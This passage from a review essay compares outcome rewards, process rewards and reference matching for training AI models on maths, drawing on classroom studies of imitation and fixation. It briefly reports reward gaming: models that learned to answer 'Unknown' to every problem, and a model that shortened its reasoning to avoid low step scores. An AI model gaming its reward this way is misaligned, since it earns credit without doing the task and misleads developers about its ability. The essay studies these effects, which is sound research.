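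They tried many process rewards on three small models. They split solutions into steps at sentence ends, line breaks or special tags, and scored the steps with a judge model, by matching intermediate values, or by how uncertain the model was. None of these rewards worked for any model on either set. The failure of matching intermediate values is direct evidence against reference matching, but the researchers give no scores for it. It also conflicts with the results of Fu and colleagues, whose rewards for reaching reference points worked much better than an outcome reward on long artificial problems, so the details of the reward probably matter a good deal.

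Outcome rewards failed on the price problems too. The table gives the share of right answers for each size of model.

| Training | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Outcome reward, with easier problems first | 50.0% | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| Outcome reward, with a reference solution in each group | 60.6% | 99.3% | 65.7% |

The models in the first row had learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for exactly half the problems. Before training, they had solved fewer than 1% of the answerable ones, so "Unknown" was almost the only answer that earned a reward. Starting with easier problems fixed this for the two larger models.

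Liu and colleagues proposed the method in the last row, which adds the reference solution to the model's own five attempts as if the model had written it. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If all five attempts fail, the reference gets an advantage of +2.24 and each attempt gets −0.45. If all five succeed, every advantage is zero. The reference gives the model an example to learn from, but the grader still checks only the answer, so a different valid solution always earns the same reward as the reference.

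*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for more feedback. It proves limits on what outcome rewards can achieve and shows that, in certain settings, process rewards can take a model beyond what its starting version could produce. Similarly, someone opening a combination lock with four ten-digit dials may need 10,000 tries if they learn only whether it opens, but at most 40 if they learn when each dial is right. However, the theorem considers one target response per problem, just as the lock has one combination, so it doesn't account for other valid responses.

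Process rewards can also make a model's reasoning worse. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a process reward model for maths problems with images, trained on steps labelled by sampled continuations and on solutions with planted misreadings of the image. The researchers added its scores to an outcome reward, either as an average for the whole solution or step by step. Both versions did worse than the outcome reward alone on 500 test problems, and the solutions became shorter, with fewer steps. The researchers describe the result as "more passive reasoning".

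They trace the short answers to the labels. Once a solution has gone wrong, its later steps seldom lead to the right answer, so most are labeled negative. The reward model learned to give late steps low scores, and the model in training could avoid those scores by stopping early.

The reward model was still good at choosing between finished solutions, as DeepSeek's developers had also found. The researchers therefore kept the outcome reward and used the step scores only to reduce it when a solution had the right answer but its score dropped sharply from one step to the next. This worked better than an outcome reward alone. But the reward model may still wrongly score an unusual solution too low, and GRPO can magnify even a small penalty.

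### Learning to find mistakes from final verdicts

Step labels may not be necessary for training a model to check steps. Fan and colleagues trained models on 3,200 solutions to maths problems. For each solution, the model had to reason about it, label every step as right or wrong, and then give a verdict on the final answer. The reward depended only on the verdict. The researchers then tested the models on ProcessBench, where a grader must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none.

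| Model with four billion parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to reason at length | 60.3 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary version | 63.8 | 77.7 |

The scores are out of 100 and combine performance on faulty and correct solutions. The better model beat every trained process reward model in the comparison, including one 18 times its size trained on step labels. Fan and colleagues argue that checking the steps helps a model reach the right verdict, so rewarding the verdict also reinforces careful checking. Training improved the ordinary version's score by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give them without reasoning first.

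The case for grading only the final answer depends on a close link between the steps and the outcome. On tasks where a model uses tools or talks to customers, a failure may come from something the model didn't do, and the gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. One weaker model kept getting better at judging whether answers were right while it got worse at finding the wrong step. Lucky solutions, which reach the right answer through flawed steps, are also a problem, because a grader that spots the flaw and therefore calls the answer wrong loses the reward.

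The researchers also trained their models to grade solutions, not to solve problems. When they trained the ordinary version to solve problems with a reward for right answers, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Outcome rewards can produce a good checker of steps, but these results don't show that such rewards make a model's own steps sound. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) obtains step scores even more easily, by measuring how much ordinary reinforcement learning has changed the probability of each step. These scores beat those of purpose-built reward models on tasks in which models act over many steps. Supporters of process supervision could use either method, so easy-to-collect outcome labels may make step rewards more practical.

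### Benny and the answer key

Schools have also tried grading by answers alone. In *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, Erlwanger (1973) interviewed Benny, a twelve-year-old American pupil who had learned mathematics through Individually Prescribed Instruction since second grade. Pupils in the programme worked alone through worksheets and tests. An aide marked their work against an answer key, and they moved on when they scored at least 80%. Benny was among the pupils who had completed the most units, and his teacher considered him one of her best in mathematics.

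| Problem | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2/10 as a decimal | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 4/11 as a decimal | 1.5 | about 0.36 |
| 11/4 as a decimal | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 8 × 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Benny followed his own rules. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and then placed the decimal point. To add decimals, he added the digits and placed the point by counting the decimal places in the question. That method of placing the point is correct for multiplication, so when he used it to multiply, his answers matched the key.

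The key listed only one form of each answer. If it listed 1/2, the aide marked 2/4 wrong, and Benny rightly objected that the two are equal. But he also concluded that other answers marked wrong were correct answers in a different form. He thought that 2 + 0.8 was 1.0 and that 2 + 8/10 was 2 8/10, and he believed these were the same number, written in the two forms the key required. He no longer took a cross as a sign that he had made a mistake. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit, which he called "a wild goose chase".

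Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks and tried to correct these ideas. Five weeks later, Benny still gave 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4. Measuring things seemed to help more. Benny knew that his height of 157.5 cm and a friend's of 145.5 cm added up to 303.0 cm. His rule gave 30.30, so he started looking for an explanation.

Benny is a single case, and the key wasn't the only possible cause. He also worked alone, mostly filled in blanks and hardly ever discussed mathematics with anyone. Erlwanger blames the whole programme. Still, the case shows that a pupil can pass many tests while holding badly mistaken ideas, and that grading with a key can require conformity even when the method isn't graded.

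Automatic checkers can reject a correct answer because of its form, as Benny's key did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls comparing final answers "simple but brittle" for this reason. If a checker accepts "25" but rejects "5²", training treats the second answer as wrong. Many systems therefore simplify mathematical expressions before comparing them. Comparing final answers puts less pressure on a model to conform than reference matching does, because the model can learn the expected form of the last line and keep its own method.

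Answer keys also limit which questions a course can set. Erlwanger complained that the programme left out aims such as learning to think mathematically, because its designers had to define every objective as something a test could measure. Developers who train AI models only on problems with checkable answers likewise leave out most proofs.

A false rule like Benny's for adding decimals should be less likely to survive in a model. A model trained with GRPO can't correct its answers to match the key, so a rule that usually gives wrong answers keeps losing reward. Outcome rewards are more likely to preserve false rules that usually give right answers. For example, "the best rectangle is a square" works whenever the perimeter is fixed, but fails if a farmer has 20 metres of fence and uses a wall as the fourth side. A square then encloses about 44 square metres, while a 5 by 10 rectangle encloses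 50. Training on both kinds of problem would penalise the shortcut without anyone reading the reasoning, but developers have to suspect a shortcut before they can write a problem that exposes it.

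## Whether matching a reference narrows the range of solutions

If the calculations with groups of eight solutions carry over to real training, reference matching makes alternative methods rarer on problems that a model already solves reliably. Outcome rewards also make them rarer, and no published experiment seems to have measured how much further matching reduces them. The evidence comes from studies of related questions, some of which used measures that don't distinguish a new method from a new wording.

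### Counting right answers and counting methods

Researchers usually look for narrowing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled solutions is correct. They sample *n* solutions to a problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate:

> pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* solutions out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of choices with no correct solution. If 2 of 8 solutions are correct, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them contain only wrong solutions, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

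This score can rise while a model loses a method. Suppose a model attempts the rectangle problem eight times and writes three correct solutions with calculus, three correct solutions with *t* and two wrong ones. Its pass@1 is 75% and its pass@2 is about 96%. After training, it writes seven correct solutions with calculus and one wrong solution. Its pass@1 rises to 88% and its pass@2 to 100%, although it no longer uses *t*. Pass@k shows the loss only if the test includes problems that the model can't solve without that method.

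To count methods directly, researchers have to decide when two solutions differ. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines two correct solutions as following different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem or in their viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Approach-level diversity is variety in these approaches, ignoring differences in wording and notation. Calculus and the substitution with *t* are different approaches, but rewriting *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0 only changes the notation.

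Seventeen annotators applied this definition to 80 pairs of correct solutions. Two annotators labelled each pair independently, and they agreed on 64 pairs (80%). Common automatic measures, which compare word sequences or numerical summaries of meaning, matched these labels poorly. Light rewording was enough to make two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than two with different approaches. Lee and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, sort the solutions to each problem into groups by approach. Its groupings matched the human verdict on 85% of all pairs, and on 62 of the 64 on which the annotators agreed.

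They then trained two small Qwen models with GRPO and an outcome reward. The table gives the models' pass@k scores on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and the average number of approaches across 16 correct solutions to each of 150 other problems.

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| 3 billion parameters | Outcome reward | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
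| 7 billion parameters | None | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| 7 billion parameters | Outcome reward | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |

Both models improved on pass@32 while their range of approaches shrank. The count covers only correct solutions, so the approaches that became rarer had been producing right answers. The researchers kept only the 150 problems on which every version of the smaller model found at least 16 correct solutions. These problems were fairly easy for both models, so the figures don't show what happens on hard ones.

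Stronger models also miss many methods. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected human solutions to 80 American competition problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website where competitors share solutions, and sorted them into 217 strategies. One problem asks how many towers eight cubes high a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. One strategy counts the towers separately for each colour of leftover cube and adds 280, 420 and 560 to get 1,260. Another puts the leftover cube on top, so that each tower corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and a single calculation gives 1,260.

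The researchers asked each of four leading models of the time for one solution to every problem, and then separately for several distinct strategies. Two AI models matched the answers to the human strategies, and people decided the cases where the two models' matches differed.

| Model | Right answers when asked for one solution | Distinct valid strategies | Share of the 217 human strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
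| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 184 | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 59.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 46.1% |

Together the models found 175 of the human strategies and 50 valid ones that the website didn't have. They covered 36 of 37 human strategies in algebra but only 38 of 53 in geometry.

The comparison favours people, because the human total pools the ideas of many contributors while each model answered once. Two more runs on 20 of the problems found more strategies, but the best model still produced only 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems. Yang and colleagues didn't test the models before and after training, so they can't say whether training caused the gaps. Their results show that a model can solve nearly every problem and still fail to produce common alternatives when asked for them.

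### Narrowing under outcome rewards

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were all already present in the untrained models. Training made good paths more frequent, but the trained model couldn't find a correct path on some problems where the untrained model could.

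An invented example shows how this affects the scores. Before training, a model solves one problem in 60% of its attempts and another in 5%. After training, it solves the first in 95% but no longer solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 32.5% to 47.5%, but its average pass@64 falls from about 98% to 50%, because 64 attempts nearly always included at least one success on the second problem before training. The pass@32 gains that Lee and colleagues measured therefore don't contradict Yue and colleagues, since a loss may appear only with many more attempts.

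*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way past this limit. The researchers use pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, give the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then use reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This refutes the idea that reinforcement learning can never help extend a model's range, but the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the finding about ordinary outcome training still stands. Supporters of expected steps can also cite this result, because showing a model someone else's reasoning increased the number of problems it could solve.

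*DyJR* (2026) reports the largest loss of strategies and presents a training method meant to prevent it. The method stores correct solutions from the last eight training steps and penalises the model for drifting from them. To test it, the researchers sampled 16 solutions to each of 50 maths problems from three versions of a four-billion-parameter model, then used another model to sort the solutions by strategy. The table also gives each version's average accuracy on six maths tests.

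| Training | Average number of strategies | Problems with two or more strategies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 78% | 18.6% |
| Outcome reward | 1.3 | 12% | 29.8% |
| Outcome reward with DyJR | 2.2 | 58% | 34.1% |

The count includes coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, so part of the fall from 2.6 to 1.3 is harmless. Lee and colleagues, who counted only correct solutions, found smaller declines. But the DyJR version was more varied and more accurate than the version trained on outcomes alone, so improving accuracy didn't require losing that much variety.

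In another test, *DyJR* taught a model five ways of answering database questions, each marked by its own opening words. After outcome training, all 32 responses to the same question used the same opening for 95% of the questions. With the DyJR method, the responses still used at least two of the openings for 89% of the questions. The opening words don't prove that the rest of a response followed the matching way of answering.

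An outcome reward can have this effect even though it scores every correct solution the same. Suppose a group contains five correct solutions with calculus, one correct solution with *t* and two wrong attempts that use neither. Every correct solution has an advantage of +0.58, but calculus is reinforced five times and *t* only once, so calculus gains more. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a sampling bias, in which training keeps reinforcing what the model already writes most often. If the wrong attempts use the two methods in the same proportions as the correct ones, the positive and negative advantages cancel out on average for each method, and which one becomes more common depends on chance.

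### What matching could add

Matching adds pressure towards the reference's method. If the model already uses that method most, this adds to the existing pressure, and the alternatives should disappear faster. If the model rarely uses it, matching could increase variety for a while. For example, a model that uses calculus in 95% of its correct solutions and *t* in 5% will use an average of 1.56 methods in 16 correct solutions. If training on a reference with *t* brings the shares to half and half, the average rises to 2.00. If training continues until *t* has 95%, the average falls back to 1.56. Researchers who stopped at half and half would report that matching increases variety.

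Matching a reference can narrow the range of solutions only if scores depend on which reference is used, and they do. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) describes a test of science and maths problems with images. Some problems have several reference solutions, and the same model solution could get substantially different scores depending on the reference, so the researchers accept a solution that comes close to any of them.

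The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026). They trained a tiny model, with 107 million parameters, on artificial stories about relatives and about objects that change hands. A right answer received a reward of 1 if all of the model's reasoning matched the reference and 0.2 if it didn't, while a wrong answer received nothing. Valid reasoning that differed from the reference therefore received 20% of the full reward, compared with 43% for the five-step proof with *t* under *StructReward*.

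On three of the four types of task, pass@1 and pass@128 rose by similar amounts. On analogies, where the model had to apply the family relationship between one pair of people to another pair, pass@1 rose much more than pass@128. The researchers call this mode collapse and suspect that the model had settled on a single shortcut pattern. But their pass@128 counts a solution as correct only if its reasoning matches the reference, so the model could have lost every valid alternative without lowering the score. They also did not compare the model with one trained on an outcome reward. The experiment shows that training by matching can make a model better at finding the reference path. It does not show what happens to other paths.

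Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* that step rewards can preserve variety. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to analyse data by writing and running code. Half of the reward depended on the final answer and half on a process reward model, which could run code to check a step. The process reward model gave 1 for a sound step, 0.5 for a mistake that the trained model could still correct, such as a wrong file name, and 0 for an error that ruined the solution.

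The researchers tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of text. With an outcome reward alone, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising. With step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. If these figures use natural logarithms, 0.12 is the entropy of a choice between two words where the less likely one has a probability of about 2.6%, and 0.18 is the entropy when that probability is about 4.4%. Pass@3 also rose only with step scores.

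Qiu and colleagues conclude that finer rewards lead to more thorough exploration. This supports validity judging, because their grader had no reference solution and gave partial credit for trial and error, which reference matching would usually not credit. But neither higher entropy nor better pass@3 shows that the model kept more approaches, because entropy also rises when a model merely varies its wording, and pass@3 can improve without any new method.

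Palandye and colleagues compared reference matching with an outcome reward, sampling five solutions to each problem during training. But they reported results only for single attempts and didn't measure the diversity of solutions.

### Varied solutions before reinforcement learning

Many developers fine-tune a model on written solutions before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, asked whether it helps if those solutions take different routes. A program summarised each solution by the kinds of steps in it and their order. From one pool of correct solutions, the researchers selected two sets of equal size, one in which these summaries varied widely and one in which they were similar. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each set and gave both copies the same reinforcement learning.

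On types of puzzle missing from the fine-tuning data, the copy trained on varied routes had a pass@8 16.9 points higher. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 questions that the other copy missed and missed 53 that the other copy solved. The benefit was smaller when a single model had written all the solutions in the pool, averaging 3.4 to 6.2 points of pass@8 over ten maths tests.

Zhang and colleagues think varied routes give reinforcement learning more to work with, because more groups then contain both right and wrong answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of such a mixed group of eight is:

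> 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

This chance is about 4% for a problem that the model solves in 0.5% of its attempts, and 34% if a second method raises the success rate to 5%. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers found mixed results on 35 problems (54.7%) for a model trained on varied routes and on 30 (46.9%) for its counterpart. They tested only 64 problems, so the gap is a difference of five problems.

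The comparison overstates what a developer would gain in practice, because the concentrated set was narrower than an ordinary sample. The varied sets still led to better average scores than randomly selected sets on three public collections of solutions. The program's summaries can also reflect wording, and the main results measure problems solved, not how many approaches remained.

Smaller variations in solutions seem to help less. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote solutions with rules of algebra and logic, for example by replacing *a*(*b* + *c*) with *ab* + *ac*. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two Qwen models scored less than 0.1 points higher on GSM8K with the rewritten solutions than with the originals, while a Llama model scored 3.9 points higher. All three also improved on a logic test, by 1.3 to 2.7 points, but the comparison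 models for that test were trained on answers without reasoning. Few people would call these rewritings different strategies, so the weak results don't count against the findings of Zhang and colleagues.

In both papers, the model copies solutions before it is trained with an outcome reward. If the benefit also holds when a model is rewarded for matching a reference, developers should collect references that solve similar problems by different methods, even if a uniform style would be easier to check.

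### The missing experiment

Researchers could compare matching with validity judging on identical copies of a model, using the 469 problems for which Lee and colleagues found at least three workable approaches. They would write a reference solution for every problem and train another copy with an outcome reward. The step scores from matching and from validity judging would need the same weight relative to the final answer.

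The reference should use the model's most common method on a random half of the problems and a rare method on the other half. If rewarding matches to the reference moves the model towards the rare method and the other rewards don't, the reference must be the cause. If the references used only common methods, this effect would be hard to distinguish from the narrowing that outcome rewards cause anyway.

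A judge not used in training should then count the different approaches in 16 correct solutions to each problem. Researchers should repeat this count at several points during training, in case an early increase reverses. Lee and colleagues measured declines of 0.2 to 0.5 approaches, so the researchers would have to train several models with each reward to distinguish a real difference from chance. They should also check whether the validity judge wrongly rejects some approaches more often than others, since that would also narrow the range.

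### Fixation and flexibility in people

Psychologists have studied a similar narrowing in people. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems in a row that worked this way, he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The same formula works here, but 23 − 3 is much quicker.

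Most people who had done the practice problems kept using the long formula, while those who had skipped them usually found the short solution. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the formula gives 42, and many people who had practised it failed to find 28 − 3. When Luchins had people write "Don't be blind" on their papers, the habit weakened but didn't disappear.

Participants formed the habit through repeated success with one formula, and nobody marked them down for using another method. This makes the experiment a closer parallel to outcome rewards than to reference matching. The habit led them to do some unnecessary work on the problem with a target of 20 and kept them from solving the one with a target of 25.

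Teaching can work against such habits. In 2007, Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Jon Star reported an experiment in which 70 seventh-grade students learned to solve equations from worked examples of different methods. For instance, a student can solve 3(*x* + 1) = 15 by first multiplying out the bracket or by first dividing both sides by 3. Some students compared two methods side by side, while others studied the same methods one at a time. Those who compared methods improved more in solving equations and in flexibility, which means knowing several methods and being able to choose an efficient one. The two groups improved equally in understanding the concepts.

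In *Flexibility in problem solving* (2008), Star and Rittle-Johnson worked with 132 sixth-grade students, who solved equations for three hours. The researchers prompted some of them to find several ways of solving a problem and showed some of them efficient methods directly. Each measure increased flexibility, and neither interfered with the other. Showing students a preferred method therefore need not make them less flexible. This supports using reference solutions as examples, but as in the worked-example studies, the students lost no credit for using another method. The methods were also similar to one another. Yang and colleagues mention this kind of flexibility as falling short of the differences in strategy they set out to count.

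### When narrowing does harm

Using fewer methods can be a sign of progress. Someone who has seen that every tower of eight cubes corresponds to an arrangement of all nine has little reason to go back to adding up three cases. An outcome reward encourages this kind of settling, because a method that fails more often earns less. Matching can favour a worse method. Suppose a model gets the right answer in 90% of its attempts with *t* and in 70% of its attempts with calculus, and the reference uses calculus. With the rewards that *StructReward* gives to the two solutions, and 0.10 for a wrong answer in the right format, the average rewards are:

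> with *t*: 0.9 × 0.5225 + 0.1 × 0.10 ≈ 0.48
>
> calculus: 0.7 × 1.2125 + 0.3 × 0.10 ≈ 0.88

In this example, training would therefore move the model towards the less reliable method, leaving it with fewer methods and more wrong answers. Calculus would keep its lead as long as it succeeded in more than about 34% of attempts.

Variety can also be worth keeping when no method is better than the others. Lee and colleagues gave three fairly weak models a fixed number of attempts at each problem and told them which approach to use in each attempt. They then compared sets of solutions that covered few approaches with sets that covered many, keeping the average quality of a solution the same. Sets with more approaches did better on pass@k, and also when the final answer was the most common one or came from the solution a grader picked as best. This is probably because attempts that use the same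 method tend to share mistakes.

When the researchers fine-tuned a model to look for several approaches, its accuracy improved mainly on problems where it could carry out each one. A method that a model can name but not carry out adds little, so a developer can drop it without losing much.

How much narrowing matters therefore depends on how people use the model. Someone who wants one answer to a routine problem may need only one dependable method. A tutor needs more than one, because pupils choose their own methods. If a pupil has written the sides of the rectangle as 5 + *t* and 5 − *t* and got stuck, a model that can only use calculus will have to ask the pupil to start again.

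## Whether it teaches imitation or understanding

A model that always solves the rectangle problem with calculus may have learned why the method works, or only which lines usually follow one another. The solution looks the same either way, so nobody can tell from that problem which the model has learned. Experiments in Swedish schools suggest that students learn more from working out a method than from being given one. The results for AI models are harder to interpret, and few of them come from reference matching.

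### What counts as understanding

One way to test for understanding is to change the problem so that the usual steps no longer work. If the farmer has 20 metres of fence and uses a wall as the fourth side, then *l* + 2*w* = 20, and calculus still works: *A* = 20*w* − 2*w*², *A*′ = 20 − 4*w*, so *w* = 5 and *l* = 10. Someone who has memorised the reference solution writes *w* = 10 − *l* as before and gets an area of 25 instead of 50. A teacher can also plant a mistake, such as *A*′ = 10 − *l*, and ask students to find it, or ask why a step holds, for instance why the derivative is zero at a maximum and whether a zero derivative is enough to prove one.

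Imitation can be enough to pass any of these tests. A student may have memorised the problem with the wall too, or may spot the planted mistake because the line differs from one they remember. Students can also learn explanations by heart. The pupils Wertheimer observed could repeat the proof that moves a triangle from one end of a parallelogram to the other, but got stuck on a parallelogram in an unusual position and on a different figure to which the same argument applied.

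If the parallelogram stands on a short side and leans so far that a perpendicular from an upper corner misses the base, the pupils' cut is impossible. Someone who understands that the cut only rearranges the area can turn the page until a longer side is at the bottom and make the same cut.

Schoenfeld recounts another of Wertheimer's examples, in which pupils had to calculate (274 + 274 + 274) / 3. Many who were fluent in arithmetic added the three numbers and divided by 3, although the answer is plainly 274. Every step was valid and the result was right, so their work would have earned full marks under either an outcome reward or a validity judge, and also under reference matching if the reference solution did the addition too.

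Teachers can also encourage imitation without meaning to. Schoenfeld describes pupils who learned that certain words in a problem indicate which operation to use, such as "left" for subtraction. Some pupils then circled the numbers and read the problem backwards from the last word, because the key word usually comes near the end. This works for "John has 8 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?" but fails for "John gave away 5 apples and has 3 left. How many did he have?"

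### Imitative and creative reasoning

Lithner (2017), in *Principles for designing mathematical tasks that enhance imitative and creative reasoning*, distinguishes two ways of solving a task. In imitative reasoning, a student recalls an answer or follows a procedure from memory, a textbook or another person. In creative mathematical reasoning, which doesn't take unusual talent, the student must work out a line of reasoning that is new to them (or reconstruct a forgotten one), be able to give arguments for it, and base those arguments on the mathematical properties of the problem.

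Students can solve many problems by imitation. Norqvist, Jonsson and Lithner (2023) point out in *Shifts in student attention on algorithmic and creative practice tasks* that nine-year-olds can learn to differentiate simple polynomials without grasping what a function or a derivative is. The area formula 10*l* − *l*² is one of these polynomials, so such a child could write the middle lines of the reference solution. Lithner cites a study of textbooks from twelve countries in which students could solve 79% of the tasks by imitating a given procedure and another 13% by adapting one slightly. Only 9% required them to construct a method.

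The distinction depends on how a student arrived at a solution, so the same solution can be imitative for one student and creative for another. A student who works out from scratch that the area stops growing at the maximum is reasoning creatively, even if every line agrees with the reference, while one who copied the trick with *t* from a friend is imitating. A grader that sees only the steps can't tell these students apart, whether it compares the steps with a reference or judges their validity.

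Lithner defines understanding a solution as being able to justify mathematically why its method suits the task. He concedes that such understanding is much harder to measure than the ability to use the method, and that his research programme at Umeå University has only begun to measure it.

### Practising with and without a given method

In 2014, Bert Jonsson, Mathias Norqvist, Yvonne Liljekvist and Johan Lithner published the experiment that most of this research builds on. They divided 89 students into two groups matched on mathematics grades, gender and cognitive ability. Both groups spent about half an hour on 14 sets of tasks on a computer. In a typical task, students saw a row of squares made of matches and had to work out how many matches a longer row would need. One group also got the method, *y* = 3*x* + 1, where *y* is the number of matches and *x* the number of squares, with an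 example of how to use it. The other group had to find a method on its own, for instance by noticing that each new square needs three more matches and the first needs one extra.

In *Creative and algorithmic reasoning* (Bergqvist and Norqvist, 2022), students who were given a method got about 95% of the answers right during practice, while those without one got just over 60%. When both groups took the same test a week later, the students who had practiced without a method scored 0.73 standard deviations higher. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student in that group outscored about 77% of the other group. The gap was widest among students with the lowest cognitive test scores.

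Other experiments had the same main result. Karlsson Wirebring, Lithner and colleagues (2015), in *Learning mathematics without a suggested solution method*, tested 73 participants in a brain scanner six days after practice. Those who had created their own method again did better, although they had fewer numerical questions on each task. They also showed less activity in a brain region associated with remembering arithmetic facts. Norqvist tried to improve the given method by having experienced teachers write explanations of why it works. Lithner reports that the explanations made no difference to the 104 students' test scores.

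A student can remember 3*x* + 1 without understanding it, so *Gaining Mathematical Understanding* (2020) added altered tasks to the test. One had rectangles in place of squares. If each rectangle is two matches long and one match high, every new one needs five matches and the formula becomes 5*x* + 1, though the reasoning is the same. The study randomly assigned 137 students to practise with or without a method, for the same length of time. The table gives the share of correct answers a week later.

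| Test question | Method given in practice | No method given |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for a practised task | 8% | 20% |
| Numerical answer to a practised task | 26% | 42% |
| Formula for an altered task | 12% | 19% |
| Numerical answer to an altered task | 27% | 35% |

The students who had found their own methods did better on all four measures. But their lead on numerical answers was 16 points for practised tasks and only 8 for altered ones, so part of the benefit was probably better memory for the tasks themselves. They still failed about two thirds of the altered tasks, so their understanding was modest.

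In a second experiment, 51 students practised some tasks with a method and others without, then took a multiple-choice test. They scored 53% on altered tasks of the kind they had practised without a method and 46% on altered tasks of the kind they had practised with one. Neither experiment reproduced the large gain for weaker students in 2014. In the second, before any correction for guessing, weaker students scored slightly lower on altered tasks after practising without a method (29% against 33%), while stronger students scored higher (69% against 58%).

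One objection is that the test resembled only one group's practice, since neither the test nor that group's practice included a method. Jonsson and others examined this in 2016. *Gaining Mathematical Understanding* reports that they estimated the average effect of this resemblance at 0.27 standard deviations and the effect of effort at 1.34.

A more serious limitation is that nearly all the repeats come from the same research programme and use similar tasks, and some share data. *Creative Mathematical Reasoning* (Jonsson, Mossegård and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed data from the 137 students in the 2020 paper, so it isn't a further repeat. It found that enjoyment of hard thinking predicted test scores only among students who had worked without being given a method.

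Eye tracking suggests why students remembered the given method so poorly. They reread it on every task and hardly looked at the picture of the matches, although Norqvist and colleagues had expected them to learn it over a series of similar tasks and stop looking at it. Students who weren't given a method studied the picture, seemed to build a method from it and could later recall it. However, Bergqvist and Norqvist observed ten student teachers who had practised both ways and found that they used much the same strategies on the test whichever way they had practised a task. Ten participants are too few to rule out a difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that being given a method determines how a student will work later.

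### What the experiment implies for rewards

The experiment varied what students saw during practice, not how they were graded, so it is at most indirect evidence against rewarding the expected steps. No student lost marks for using a different method. In the 2020 version, both groups saw the right answer after each attempt.

The group without a method was therefore much like a model trained with an outcome reward, while the group with the method was closer to a model fine-tuned to copy demonstrations. A model trained by reference matching is somewhere in between. Under *StructReward*, it has to produce the whole solution itself, as the successful students did, but gets full credit only if its results match the reference. If the benefit comes from the effort of producing a method, reference matching should keep some of it. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* should keep less, because its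 prompts supply all the expert's earlier steps.

None of these experiments included a group of students who had to find a method themselves but got marks only for the expected one. Such students might learn as much as the group that worked freely, or they might stop exploring and try to guess what the marker wants, much as Benny looked for patterns in the answer key.

### Models that learn from wrong or irrelevant steps

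Models can learn to solve problems from examples with faulty reasoning, whereas a student who copies a worked solution full of mistakes should learn little from it. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of how a search program had found the path, and the models learned to write a similar record before answering. Models trained on records unrelated to their mazes found correct paths about as often as models trained on correct records, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Even models trained on correct records sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct path.

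Correct-looking steps before a right answer therefore don't prove that a model used those steps to find it. This weakens the common argument that expected steps should be rewarded because a model that reproduces them has learned the reasoning they express. But the models in this experiment copied records and received no reward for separate steps. With reference matching, an irrelevant reference would make the reward close to useless, because a model can't work out from the problem what such a reference contains. In *P2S*, even choosing the reference at random from the available candidates gave worse results than using no step scores.

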